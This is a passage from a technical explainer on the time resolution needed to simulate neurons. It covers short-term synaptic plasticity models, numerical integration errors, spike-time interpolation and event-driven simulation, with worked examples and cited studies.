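This rule is probably stricter than the biology. If glutamate from one volley can help another 20 ms later, the program should let the count fade gradually instead of dropping it after 4 ms. The fading count could be updated in coarse steps, but the program would still need to distinguish a tight volley from scattered spikes if the branch responds to them differently. An intermediate step size may be enough for some purposes. The Loihi detector uses steps of about 3.3 ms, so its 50 ms time constant spans about 15 steps.

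### Imitating a pyramidal cell in 1 ms bins

Beniaguev and colleagues tested how large an artificial neural network must be to reproduce the output of a detailed layer 5 cell model, based on a rat neuron. They trained the network to predict the cell's voltage and output spikes from its input spikes, all in 1 ms bins. They chose this width because a spike lasts about a millisecond, so each bin can hold at most one spike. They did not compare 1 ms bins with wider ones, so their result doesn't show that a cortical cell needs 1 ms resolution.

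The inputs were also a weak test of precise timing. Each synapse received random spikes whose average rate changed smoothly over timescales from 10 ms to 1 second, so some spikes coincided by chance, but none were deliberately synchronized to within a millisecond.

Beniaguev and colleagues scored the network's predictions in 1 ms bins. The simulated cell fired about once a second, so about one bin in 1,000 contained a spike. To turn the predictions into spikes, they chose a threshold that would produce false alarms in 0.2% of the empty bins, or about two for every real spike. Some of those false alarms may be real spikes placed in a neighbouring bin. The researchers note that a prediction that was perfect except for a 1 ms delay would score no hits, although it would be a very good prediction.

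How much past input the network needed depended on the cell. For a simple integrate-and-fire neuron with a 20 ms time constant, a network with a single hidden unit did well with 80 ms of past input, after which only 2% of an input's effect remains in the neuron. For the layer 5 cell with NMDA currents, a network with one hidden layer and 43 ms of input fell short, while a seven-layer network succeeded. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a longer history, because the networks also differed in depth. However, Beniaguev and colleagues found that, for a fixed total history, the way the network divided that history among its layers made little difference.

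An earlier version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) reports that a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the cell without its NMDA currents, when the input was increased to keep the cell firing at a similar rate. The published version gives five to eight layers for the full cell and again only one without NMDA receptors. NMDA currents last longer and also depend on the voltage that neighbouring inputs produce, so the extra layers may reflect interactions between inputs as much as a need for longer memory.

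In the network for the full cell, connections from the uppermost dendrites tended to spread over longer periods than those from dendrites near the cell body. Beniaguev and colleagues took this as a sign that precise timing matters less for distant inputs. If so, a model might use different time resolutions for different parts of one cell.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell at the same 1 ms resolution with about 8,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million for the earlier network. Much of the reduction came from carrying forward a small set of slowly fading values and updating them at every step, instead of reading a whole stretch of past input for each prediction, as the earlier network does.

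The cell had 1,278 input channels in their version of the task, so 100 ms of input in 1 ms bins contains 127,800 values. Their model instead keeps one fading trace per channel and about 20 other memory values, roughly 1,300 in all. A program can therefore maintain a long memory without storing every past spike or using a coarser time step.

Memory values with a time constant of about 25 ms worked well, even though the simulated NMDA current decayed with a time constant of 70 ms. The memory values can influence one another, so together they can hold information for longer than any one of them alone. But the fit may underestimate the memory of a real cell, because the simulated synapses had a fixed decay time, whereas lingering glutamate in slices can sustain plateaus for 200 to 500 ms.

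Spieler and colleagues did vary the bin width in another task, in which their model received two spoken digits, encoded as spikes, and had to output their sum. The input lasted about two seconds, and the model had to retain the first digit while the second arrived. Its accuracy fell as the bins widened from 1 to 100 ms, because wide bins blurred the sounds. By contrast, an LSTM, an older type of artificial network, did worse with bins narrower than 50 ms, because two seconds then became so many steps that training could no longer link the first digit to the answer.

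## Synapses whose strength changes from spike to spike

At a real synapse, a spike's effect depends on how recently earlier spikes arrived, whereas the worked examples so far give every spike at a given synapse the same effect. An axon terminal keeps a small stock of vesicles, which are packets of neurotransmitter ready for release, and replacing those a spike uses up can take hundreds of milliseconds. A spike that arrives before they are replaced has fewer vesicles available and produces a smaller response, which is called short-term depression. Each spike also leaves some calcium in the terminal, which makes the next spike more likely to trigger release. This is called facilitation. The two usually occur together, and Abbott and Regehr (2004) explain that the initial chance of release largely determines which one dominates. Depression tends to dominate when that chance is high, because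 the terminal soon runs short of vesicles, and facilitation when it is low, because plenty of vesicles remain.

Varela, Sen and colleagues (1997), in *A Quantitative Description of Short-Term Plasticity at Excitatory Synapses in Layer 2/3*, found evidence in slices of rat visual cortex that these changes happen in the axon terminal. When they partly blocked the receiving cell's receptors, the responses shrank but depressed in the same pattern. When they lowered the calcium outside the cells, which reduces transmitter release, depression weakened and rapid bursts of spikes produced facilitation instead.

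### The Tsodyks–Markram model

Tsodyks, Pawelzik and Markram (1998), in *Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses*, describe both effects with two changing quantities. R is the share of the synapse's resources that is available, roughly the share of vesicles ready for release. u is the share of the available resources that a spike uses. Between spikes, R recovers towards 1 and u decays towards 0:

dR/dt = (1 − R)/τ_rec

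du/dt = −u/τ_facil

When a spike arrives, three things happen in order:

1. u rises by U(1 − u), where U is a constant.
2. The synapse produces a response of size A × u × R, where A is the response it would give if it used all its resources at once.
3. R falls by u × R, the amount just used.

U is the share used by the first spike after a long rest, τ_rec is the time constant of recovery from depression, and τ_facil is the time constant of the decay of facilitation. In a purely depressing synapse, u always equals U. The full model also includes how long the current lasts after each spike, but this is only a few milliseconds and hardly affects recovery.

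Tsodyks and colleagues used a U of 0.5 and a τ_rec of 800 ms for a depressing synapse between two pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex. For a facilitating synapse from a pyramidal cell to an inhibitory neuron, they used a U of 0.03, a τ_rec of 130 ms and a τ_facil of 530 ms, which reproduced the recordings from one such connection.

### Five spikes with different spacing

Suppose five spikes reach the depressing synapse at 20 Hz, or one every 50 ms. R is 1 when the first spike arrives, and the spike uses half of it. Over the next 50 ms, the missing half shrinks to exp(−50/800), or 0.94, of its size, so R recovers only to 0.53. The second spike uses half of that, leaving 0.27, which recovers to 0.31 before the third spike. R is down to 0.21 when the fourth spike arrives and 0.16 when the fifth does.

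Suppose the same five spikes arrive within the same 200 ms, but at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 200 ms. The table gives each response as a percentage of the first.

| Synapse and spike times | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressing, evenly spaced | 100 | 53 | 31 | 21 | 16 |
| Depressing, burst then gap | 100 | 51 | 26 | 14 | 25 |
| Facilitating, evenly spaced | 100 | 184 | 252 | 306 | 348 |
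| Facilitating, burst then gap | 100 | 190 | 263 | 318 | 338 |

At the depressing synapse, the fifth spike has a 58% larger effect after the long gap, even though the same number of spikes came before it. The total of the five responses differs by only 2%, so a later neuron that added them up over 200 ms would barely detect the change in spacing.

The facilitating synapse is much less sensitive to the spacing, and none of its responses changes by more than 5%. All five spikes fall well within its τ_facil of 530 ms, so the size of each response depends mainly on how many spikes came before it. *Information Processing with Frequency-Dependent Synaptic Connections* (Markram, Gupta and colleagues, 1998) describes facilitating synapses as able to count spikes at low firing rates.

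An error of 1 ms in a spike's timing makes little difference to the strength of either synapse. If the fifth spike in the even train comes 1 ms late, the depressing synapse's response grows by 0.7%, and if it comes 10 ms late, by about 7%. But the current also starts 1 or 10 ms late, which can matter much more to a neuron that detects coincidences.

A program could even use 50 ms steps for the strength, as long as it handled the spikes within a step one after another. The first four spikes of the uneven train fall into one step. If the program treated them as simultaneous but still lowered R after each, the responses would be 100, 50, 25 and 12.5, fairly close to the correct values. The fifth response would be 27 instead of 25. If the program instead just multiplied the number of spikes by the strength at the start of the step, the total for the burst would be 400, more than twice the correct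 191.

### The exact update and its cost

Between spikes, both equations describe simple exponential decay, so a program can jump from one spike to the next without approximation. Just after spike n, the available share is (1 − u_n)R_n, and the missing share is 1 minus that. The missing share then decays for the interval Δt until the next spike. Doing the same for u, and adding the jump when the spike arrives, gives

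u_{n+1} = U + (1 − U) u_n exp(−Δt/τ_facil)

R_{n+1} = 1 − [1 − (1 − u_n)R_n] exp(−Δt/τ_rec)

If the program stores the constants in advance, updating u takes three operations and updating R takes five. Multiplying A, u and R takes two more, and finding the interval and the two exponents takes three. That makes 13 FLOPs plus two exponentials. If each exponential takes about ten operations, the total is about 33 FLOPs per spike, close to the 40 FLOPs per synaptic event that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated. A purely depressing synapse needs only seven operations and one exponential.

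The synapse needs no computation between spikes, only storage for u, R and the time of the last spike. An event-driven simulation can therefore skip the interval between spikes, however long, and still get the exact answer. The *tsodyks_synapse* model in NEST, a widely used simulator, solves the equations exactly.

The order in which a program updates u and R at each spike matters more than small timing errors. *Short-term plasticity*, from the documentation of Brian, another simulator, writes the model so that u settles at U between spikes and rises after each response instead of before it. The two versions give identical responses, provided the program lowers R before it raises u. With a U of 0.5, the wrong order would make the first spike use 75% of the resources instead of 50%.

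A model can't always calculate u and R once per spike and reuse them for an axon's thousands of synapses, because those synapses can have different constants. *Differential signaling via the same axon of neocortical pyramidal neurons* reports recordings from three or four connected cells at once, in which one axon's synapses depressed on another pyramidal cell but facilitated on an inhibitory neuron. Even the synapses onto similar cells recovered at different rates. An accurate model therefore needs a separate update for each synapse, or at least for each type.

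### How well the model predicts real synapses

Varela and colleagues tested a similar model on irregular spike trains. The model multiplies the synapse's strength by a constant factor after each spike and lets the strength recover exponentially, but it has two kinds of depression. One lasts several hundred milliseconds, and the other is weaker and lasts several seconds. They stimulated layer 4 with pulses at random intervals, averaging four per second, and recorded the response in layer 2/3. The model accounted for more than 91% of the variation in response size across one train in a single cell, and more than 97% in a recording that combined many synapses. The constants fitted to one train also predicted the responses to others.

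Most of these trains had no intervals shorter than about 30 ms, so they were a weak test of fast changes. When Varela and colleagues included shorter intervals, adding a third kind of depression with a recovery time between 10 and 100 ms improved the fit somewhat. If some synapses do recover with a time constant of 10 ms, a 1 ms error is a tenth of that, and the tolerance calculated above would be too large for rapid bursts.

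### Steady rates and sudden changes

Depression limits how much a synapse's steady effect grows with firing rate. Suppose many neurons fire independently at an average rate r, each through a synapse like the depressing one above. On average, R settles at 1/(1 + U τ_rec r). At 10 spikes per second it settles at 0.2, so the ten spikes have as much effect as two spikes through a rested synapse. At 100 spikes per second it settles at 0.024, so the hundred spikes have as much effect as 2.4. A tenfold increase in the rate therefore raises the steady effect by only about a fifth.

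The synapse transmits a sudden change in rate much better because R takes time to fall. If the rate jumps from 10 to 20 spikes per second, the effect doubles at once, from 2 to 4, and then drops back to 2.2. If it jumps from 100 to 200, the effect doubles from 2.4 to 4.9 and drops back to 2.5. Without depression, the second jump would have added ten times as much input as the first, but with depression the two add almost the same amount. This is the main result of *Synaptic depression and cortical gain control* (1997), which combined measurements with modelling. A cortical neuron receives inputs that fire at rates from less than 1 to more than 200 spikes per second, and depression keeps the fastest from masking changes in the slowest. Unlike inhibition, it does this separately for each input.

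The extra input fades faster after the jump to the higher rate. Its time constant is 1/(1/τ_rec + U r), where r is the new rate. This is 89 ms after the jump to 20 spikes per second and 10 ms after the jump to 200. A synapse with a recovery time of 800 ms can therefore produce a signal that a simulation with 50 ms steps would blur.

The balance between rate and timing signals varies from synapse to synapse. *The neural code between neocortical pyramidal neurons depends on neurotransmitter release probability* (1997) combined theory with recordings from pairs of pyramidal neurons. The response mostly reflected firing rates when depression developed slowly, and coordinated firing among the sending neurons when it developed quickly. The recorded pairs covered a wide range, which suggests that rate and timing signals lie on a continuum. According to Markram and colleagues, depressing synapses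 stop conveying steady firing rates above a limit of 5 to 30 Hz, and facilitating synapses above 70 to 130 Hz.

These results partly support both sides of the dispute over rates and timing, but the timing involved need not be very fine. Depression favours changes in the activity of a whole population, which a population rate can describe if it follows changes over tens of milliseconds. Tsodyks and colleagues derived equations for the average u and R that depend only on the firing rate. The equations agreed well with a simulation of 1,000 spike trains whose rate jumped from 0 to 15, 30 and then 80 Hz. A model without individual spikes can therefore include short-term plasticity, at least when many independent neurons fire at random, as the derivation assumes.

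### Faster recovery in human synapses

Most of these constants come from rodents, and human synapses seem to recover faster. Testa-Silva, Verhoog and colleagues (2014), in *High Bandwidth Synaptic Communication and Frequency Tracking in Human Neocortex*, recorded from connected pyramidal cells in layer 2/3, using tissue surgically removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They triggered eight spikes at 30 Hz and another after a pause. By the eighth spike, the response had fallen to 38% of its original size in human cells, 44% in young mice and 30% in adult mice. These differences were not significant. After a pause of half a second, the human response had fully recovered, while the mouse responses were still at about 70%.

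Two of the recovery times in the table come from other kinds of synapse. *Enhanced Transmission at the Calyx of Held Synapse in a Mouse Model* studied a very large synapse in the auditory brainstem, and *Kinetics and Connectivity Properties of Parvalbumin- and Somatostatin-Positive Inhibition in Layer 2/3* studied inhibitory synapses in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus.

| Synapse | Recovery time constant | 1 ms as a share of it | Source |
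|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramidal to pyramidal, layer 5 | 800 ms | 0.1% | Tsodyks and colleagues |
| Pyramidal to pyramidal, layer 2/3, adult mouse | 483 ± 91 ms | 0.2% | Testa-Silva and colleagues |
| Pyramidal to pyramidal, layer 2/3, human | 144 ± 13 ms | 0.7% | Testa-Silva and colleagues |
| Calyx of Held, normal mouse | 235 ± 51 ms | 0.4% | *Enhanced Transmission at the Calyx of Held Synapse in a Mouse Model* |
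| Inhibitory, entorhinal cortex | About 50 to 150 ms | 0.7 to 2% | *Kinetics and Connectivity Properties of Parvalbumin- and Somatostatin-Positive Inhibition in Layer 2/3* |

Faster recovery doesn't make the human synapse much more sensitive to a 1 ms error. With its average U of 0.45, the fifth response in the 20 Hz train would be 49% of the first, and a 1 ms delay would raise that response by 0.7%, the same as in the slower layer 5 synapse. R recovers more quickly, but more of it is also left, so the relative change is about the same.

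The faster recovery does let human synapses convey higher firing rates. The steady signal begins to saturate at roughly 1/(U τ_rec), which is 15 Hz for the human averages and 7 Hz for adult mice. Testa-Silva and colleagues used the fitted model to calculate how much information the size of each response carries about the interval before it. At its best firing rate, 9.1 Hz, the human synapse conveyed about four times as much information as a slowly recovering one, whose best rate was 4.5 Hz.

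*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* cites two further studies that found faster recovery in human cells. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, the 2026 review, offers a possible explanation based on synapses between pyramidal cells and fast-spiking inhibitory neurons. The release area of a human terminal has about four vesicles in position, compared with one in rats, and about six working release sites, compared with 1.6. A larger stock of vesicles would take longer to run down, but it would not by itself explain faster replacement.

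It is uncertain how strongly these synapses depress in a working brain. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* also cites a study in living animals in which excitatory responses stayed fairly stable during repeated spikes. The lower chance of release that Nolte and colleagues cited for living animals could explain the difference. If U falls from 0.5 to 0.1, in line with their figures, and τ_rec stays at 800 ms, the fifth response in the 20 Hz train is 70% of the first instead of 16%. A model with constants taken from slices could then greatly exaggerate depression.

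### Random release and variable delay

The Tsodyks–Markram equations give an average response, but a vesicle either releases its contents or doesn't. If a connection has N independent release sites and each releases with probability p, the standard deviation of the response, relative to its mean, is

√[(1 − p)/(Np)]

The model in *Pre- and postsynaptically expressed spike-timing-dependent plasticity contribute differentially to neuronal learning* has five release sites per connection. With a p of 0.5, the response varies by 45% from spike to spike, which is more than 60 times the effect of a 1 ms timing error on the strength. With a p of 0.1, it varies by 134%. Some connections are even less reliable, and *Dynamic Stochastic Synapses as Computational Units* notes that many synapses between the CA3 and CA1 regions of the hippocampus have only one release site.

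Averaging over many synapses reduces this noise, so the underlying strength still matters. Short-term plasticity also affects which spikes a synapse transmits. Abbott and Regehr compared a depressing and a facilitating model synapse, each of which transmitted about a quarter of the spikes in a 35 Hz train. The depressing synapse spaced its transmissions fairly regularly because each release made another one less likely for a while. The facilitating synapse transmitted in clusters, and the intervals between its transmissions were about twice as variable, relative to their mean, as those of the depressing synapse.

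Random release adds little computation to a simulation, because the program draws a random number when a spike arrives and still does nothing between spikes. In the model by Maass and Zador (1998), the depression variable changes only when a spike causes release, so if release is rare, most spikes do not change it.

The delay between a spike and its effect also varies, which limits how precisely a single synapse can transmit timing. Varela and colleagues classed a response as coming directly from the stimulated axons if it began 1.5 to 4 ms after the pulse and its delay varied by less than 1 ms. Because this was a selection rule, 1 ms is an upper limit on the variation in the responses they kept, not an average for all synapses. If the delay at a typical synapse varies by a few tenths of a millisecond, simulating its spikes to the nearest 0.01 ms adds nothing for that synapse alone. But a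 neuron that combines hundreds of synapses can average out much of the variation, as in the auditory brainstem.

### Learning from the order of spikes

Spike timing can also change a synapse's strength for hours or longer, through spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In the classic form, a synapse strengthens if its spike arrives up to about 20 ms before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if it arrives up to a few tens of milliseconds afterwards. An error of 1 or 2 ms can matter far more here than in short-term plasticity, because it can reverse the order of two nearly simultaneous spikes and turn strengthening into weakening. The windows differ between cells, and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that the rules for pyramidal cells in layer 2/3 differ between humans and rodents. Researchers also dispute how much this plasticity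 contributes to learning in living animals. Much of the evidence comes from slices in which experimenters paired spikes dozens of times at fixed intervals, whereas spikes in a living brain arrive irregularly. Sceptics argue that firing rates, the voltage in the dendrite and chemicals such as dopamine may matter more than the exact order of spikes. If they are right, a model may not need millisecond timing to learn. If the classic rule holds, a program with 10 ms steps would lose the order of any two spikes within the same step.

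## The time step needed for an accurate simulation

A simulation's time step has to be short enough to solve the model's equations accurately, even where nothing in the brain depends on such fine timing. How short depends on the equations, the method of solving them and the errors the modeller will accept.

### Forward Euler on the leaky membrane

The simplest method, forward Euler, takes the slope at the start of a step and assumes that it stays the same until the end. For the leaky membrane and a time step h, this gives

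v(t + h) = v(t) + (h/τ)[−v(t) + R I(t)]

With no input, forward Euler multiplies the voltage by 1 − h/τ at each step. The correct factor is exp(−h/τ), which is slightly larger, so the simulated voltage decays too fast. In the example with a 12 ms time constant, a volley raised the membrane voltage by 6 mV, of which 2.21 mV should remain after 12 ms.

| Time step | Voltage after 12 ms | Error |
|---|---|---|
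| 0.1 ms | 2.20 mV | −0.4% |
| 1 ms | 2.11 mV | −4.3% |
| 4 ms | 1.78 mV | −19% |
| 12 ms | 0 mV | −100% |

The error in one step is roughly proportional to h². But halving h also doubles the number of steps, so the error at a given moment shrinks only in proportion to h. Each further correct digit therefore requires ten times as much computing.

The method fails altogether if the step is too long. If h is more than τ, the factor 1 − h/τ is negative and the voltage changes sign at every step. If h is more than 2τ, the factor is below −1 and the voltage also grows in magnitude, so the stability limit is 2τ, or 24 ms for this membrane. With steps of 30 ms, the 6 mV in the example becomes −9, then 13.5, then −20 mV, although no current is flowing. Staying below the limit does not ensure accuracy, since the answer is already badly wrong at 4 ms.

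Better methods give more accuracy for the same amount of computation. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method calculates the slope at four points in each step and combines them. Three 4 ms steps take twelve slope calculations, the same number as twelve 1 ms forward Euler steps, but the error after 12 ms is 0.014% instead of 4.3%.

### The fast sodium gate

A leaky integrate-and-fire model only marks the time of a spike. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations also calculate its shape, from sodium and potassium currents that depend on gates in the membrane. The fastest gate, m, controls the opening of the sodium channels and obeys

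dm/dt = α(1 − m) − βm

Here α is the rate at which closed gates open and β is the rate at which open gates close, and both depend on voltage. The equation again describes exponential decay, towards a target that depends on the voltage, with time constant 1/(α + β). With the standard rate functions, the time constant is 0.24 ms at rest and 0.13 ms when the voltage is 100 mV above rest, near the peak of a spike. The corresponding stability limits for forward Euler are 0.47 and 0.27 ms.

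This method therefore doesn't work with a 1 ms step. At rest, about 5% of the gates should be open. If the share starts 1 percentage point too high and the voltage is held fixed, each step reverses the sign of the error and makes it 3.2 times as large. After three steps, the calculated share of open gates is −28%.

The voltage can be harder to simulate accurately than the gate, because the membrane's conductance rises greatly during a spike and shortens its time constant. If a quarter of the model's maximum sodium conductance is open, the time constant falls to 0.033 ms and forward Euler's stability limit falls to 0.067 ms, which is shorter than a 0.1 ms step. The channels close again within a fraction of a millisecond, so the voltage does not necessarily diverge, but forward Euler can distort the spike.

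The smallest time constant in the equations limits the step even when everything of interest happens slowly. Mathematicians call such equations stiff.

### Operation counts and the steps behind them

The best-known comparison of neuron models is *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004). It counts the floating-point operations needed to simulate 1 ms of each model with forward Euler, using a time step for each that gives "reasonable numerical accuracy".

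| Model | Operations per step | Step | Operations per simulated ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4, plus a comparison with the threshold | 1 ms | 5 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 7 | 1 ms | 7 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo | 18 | 0.25 ms | 72 |
| Wilson | 45 | 0.25 ms | 180 |
| Morris–Lecar | 60 | 0.1 ms | 600 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1,200 |

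The last four models use shorter steps because they have to trace the shape of each spike. Izhikevich's own model has two variables, a voltage and a slower recovery variable, and resets both after a spike. He showed that it could produce all 20 of the firing patterns he considered important, such as bursts and delayed spikes. He called the leaky integrate-and-fire model one of the worst to use in simulations because it could produce so few of these patterns. The Hodgkin–Huxley model could also produce all 20, but he thought it took too much computation to simulate more than a small number of neurons.

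By this count, simulating a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron requires 92 times as much computation as simulating an Izhikevich neuron. This is the product of a factor of ten from the time step and a factor of about nine from the equations. The factor of ten is less reliable because Izhikevich did not require the models to be equally accurate. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), which reproduces the counts, describes the steps as illustrative choices and notes that accuracy also depends on the synapses, the solver and the tolerance for errors in spike times.

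Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, instead chose the time step each model needed for accuracy. They solved the leaky integrate-and-fire, Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models with three methods: forward Euler, fourth-order Runge–Kutta and exponential Euler, which treats the coefficients as constant during a step and solves the resulting equation exactly. They measured the errors in voltage over a single spike and in firing frequency. Leaky integrate-and-fire still needed the least computation, but the other two models needed similar amounts.

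The 92-fold difference in operations would disappear if the Izhikevich model needed steps of 0.01 ms, because it would then take 1,300 operations per millisecond, slightly more than Izhikevich counted for Hodgkin–Huxley. A Hodgkin–Huxley simulation can also use less computation by looking up the gate rates in a table instead of calculating exponentials each time.

Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017), in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, extended the comparison using the same three models and methods. They tested steps of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 ms, with constant currents that produced about 70, 90 or 120 spikes per second. They ran each simulation for 10, 100 and 1,000 ms and compared it with a Runge–Kutta solution at 0.0001 ms. They scored accuracy by how many spikes coincided with the reference and how closely the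 voltage followed it. They measured computational cost by processor time, which they considered more precise than a count of operations.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model had the best combined score for accuracy and computational efficiency at every duration and firing rate, and the Izhikevich model had the worst. The Izhikevich model's processor time was also closer to that of Hodgkin–Huxley than to that of leaky integrate-and-fire. The scores differ largely because a model that resets abruptly introduces a timing error at each spike, and under constant current the errors add up. In one run at 70 spikes per second, with forward Euler and 0.05 ms steps, the Izhikevich neuron's spikes had shifted by nearly a whole interspike interval after one second. The Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which has no reset, showed a negligible shift.

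These results undermine the idea that Hodgkin–Huxley necessarily needs about a hundred times as much computation, but the new ranking depends on how much weight the score gives to accuracy and computation. All the tests used regular firing under constant current, so the ranking may not hold for other conditions. The scores compare each program with the exact solution of its own equations, not with a real neuron. An Izhikevich model run with a 1 ms time step is in effect a slightly different model, and it might match a recorded cell just as well after its constants are adjusted. That could be enough for a rough estimate of the brain's computing needs.

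### False synchrony

Timing errors in single neurons can change how a whole network behaves. Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998), in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, examined large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons that can synchronize. They found that forward Euler and a second-order Runge–Kutta method needed very small time steps to reproduce the synchrony correctly.

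NEST's *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations* uses a small version of their network, with 128 identical excitatory neurons, each connected to every neuron, including itself. A steady current alone would make each neuron fire about every 20 ms, and the starting voltages space the neurons about 0.08 ms apart in that cycle. The measure of synchrony is the variance of the average voltage divided by the average variance of the individual voltages. It is 1 if all the voltages move together and about 0.008 if the 128 neurons are independent.

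Suppose a program runs this network with 1 ms steps and checks for spikes only at the end of each step. About 13 neurons will cross the threshold during a typical early step. The program gives all 13 the same spike time and resets them to the same voltage. They also receive the same input, so they fire together for the rest of the simulation, even though the equations may not produce these synchronous groups.

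Calculating the membrane potential exactly does not remove this error, because the error comes from restricting spikes to the grid of time steps. NEST's example uses exact membrane updates and steps of only 0.031 ms, but still compares spikes on the grid with more precisely timed ones to show the artificial synchrony. Most brain models are less vulnerable than this network because their neurons differ and receive different inputs, which can undo accidental synchrony. But a modeller who studies synchrony can't assume that a step smaller than the neurons' jitter is small enough.

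### Exact updates and interpolated spikes

A program can avoid forward Euler's error between spikes by using the leaky membrane's exact solution, which only requires multiplying the voltage by exp(−h/τ) at every step. When synaptic currents also change over time, a small matrix replaces this single number. The step size h then doesn't affect the voltage's accuracy, as long as no spike arrives or is fired partway through a step.

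The threshold still causes an error. As NEST's *Scheduling and simulation flow* explains, a neuron in that simulator normally fires if its voltage is above the threshold at the end of a step. Suppose a steady current would eventually raise the 12 ms membrane to 18 mV above rest, and the threshold is 9 mV. The exact solution is

v(t) = 18[1 − exp(−t/12)]

It reaches the threshold at 12 ln 2, or 8.318 ms. With 1 ms steps, the program finds 8.758 mV at 8 ms and 9.497 mV at 9 ms, so it records a spike at 9 ms, 0.68 ms late. If it draws a straight line between the two voltages instead, it gets

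8 + (9 − 8.758)/(9.497 − 8.758) = 8.327 ms

The error is now 0.009 ms. With linear interpolation, the largest possible error for this membrane is h²/(8τ), so cutting the step h from 1 ms to 0.1 ms reduces it a hundredfold but reduces the largest rounding error only tenfold.

The program should also correct the reset. If the neuron fires at 8.327 ms and immediately starts charging again, its voltage at 9 ms should be 0.98 mV, not zero. Without these corrections, every interval lasts 9 ms instead of 8.318 ms, and the neuron fires 111 times a second instead of 120. A coarse step can therefore give the wrong firing rate, even in a model that does not use exact spike times.

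*A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics for Computational Neuroscience* (2025) describes a partial remedy that takes less computation. After a spike, the program subtracts the threshold from the voltage instead of setting the voltage to zero, so any excess counts towards the next spike. For a neuron that charges at a constant rate, the error in the firing rate then approaches zero as the run gets longer. But in the leaky example, subtraction would leave 0.50 mV at 9 ms, about half the correct value, because the voltage rises more slowly near the threshold than just after a reset.

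*Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks* (Shelley and Tao, 2001) analyses Runge–Kutta methods that interpolate spike times and correct the reset. A fourth-order version gave six-digit accuracy in a fully connected network with a step of 0.5 ms. That step is five times as long as the one Izhikevich gave for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, but the result is far more accurate than it could be if spike times were rounded to 0.5 ms.

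An accurate simulation needs precise times for incoming spikes as well as outgoing ones. In *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007) tested a neuron that received about 16,000 input spikes a second. When they rounded either the incoming or the outgoing spikes to the time grid, the timing error shrank only in proportion to the step. When they timed both precisely and used cubic interpolation, the error shrank with the fourth power of the step, so halving the step cut the error by a factor of 16.

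When a spike arrives, their faster method calculates the effect it will have by the end of the step. The equations are linear, so the program can add these effects in any order and doesn't have to store or sort the spikes. In a network of 12,800 neurons, rounding spike times to the grid was faster if an error of more than 0.023 ms was acceptable. For smaller errors, the interpolating method was faster because it could use longer steps. The crossover depends on the input rate, since each incoming spike adds computation.

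### Implicit and adaptive methods

Interpolation doesn't solve the problem of stiff equations. One remedy is to use the slope at the end of the step instead of the beginning. For a leaky membrane with no input, this method, backward Euler, gives

v(t + h) = v(t)/(1 + h/τ)

With backward Euler, the result never changes sign or grows, however long the step, so the method is stable. It can still be inaccurate with a long step. With a 30 ms step, the 6 mV in the first example falls to 1.7 mV instead of the correct 0.5 mV. Backward Euler is an implicit method, which means that the new value appears on both sides of the equation and the program has to solve for it. In a branching neuron, the voltages of neighbouring pieces of dendrite depend on one another, so the program solves for all of them together. NEURON, a simulator designed for such cells, uses backward Euler by default.

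NEURON can also adapt the time step during a simulation. The user sets an error tolerance, and the program takes short steps during a spike and longer ones when little is changing. This works well for a single cell with occasional input, but in a busy network each incoming spike can change the equations abruptly and force the program back to short steps.

### When event-driven simulation saves work

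An event-driven program can update neurons, as well as synapses, only when spikes occur. This is simplest when each incoming spike changes the voltage at once and the voltage only decays afterwards, because only an excitatory input can then push the neuron over the threshold. If synaptic currents take time to rise, the neuron may cross the threshold between inputs. The program then has to predict when each neuron will fire and revise the prediction whenever another spike arrives.

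*Bullet Trains* (2026) uses this approach to train spiking networks with exact spike times. In its tests, a program with 1 ms steps got the spike time wrong at nearly every synaptic strength. Because the program could not resolve spike times within a step, small shifts in spike timing also could not guide its learning.

An event-driven simulation can lose its advantage when a neuron has many synapses. Morrison and colleagues consider a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second. An input arrives every 0.1 ms on average, so an event-driven program updates the neuron as often as a clock-driven one with 0.1 ms steps, and must also keep the events in order. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025) makes a similar calculation with 3 spikes per second and gets an input every 0.03 ms. At that rate, however, each synapse receives a spike only about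 once every 3,000 steps of 0.1 ms. Many simulators therefore combine the two approaches, updating synapses only when spikes arrive and neurons at every step.

In such a hybrid, a shorter time step adds computation only for the neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* estimates that synapses account for most of the computation in a leaky integrate-and-fire network with more than about 5,000 neurons at 1 ms steps, or 50,000 at 0.1 ms steps.

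On large machines, a processor must also avoid handling a later spike before an earlier one arrives from another processor. According to *OACM* (2026), a cautious event-driven simulation requires connected neurons to wait for one another. But if synaptic delays mean that every spike takes at least 1 ms to have an effect, the processors can work separately for 1 ms and then exchange spikes, even if each neuron uses much shorter steps or exact spike times.

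### What counts as accurate

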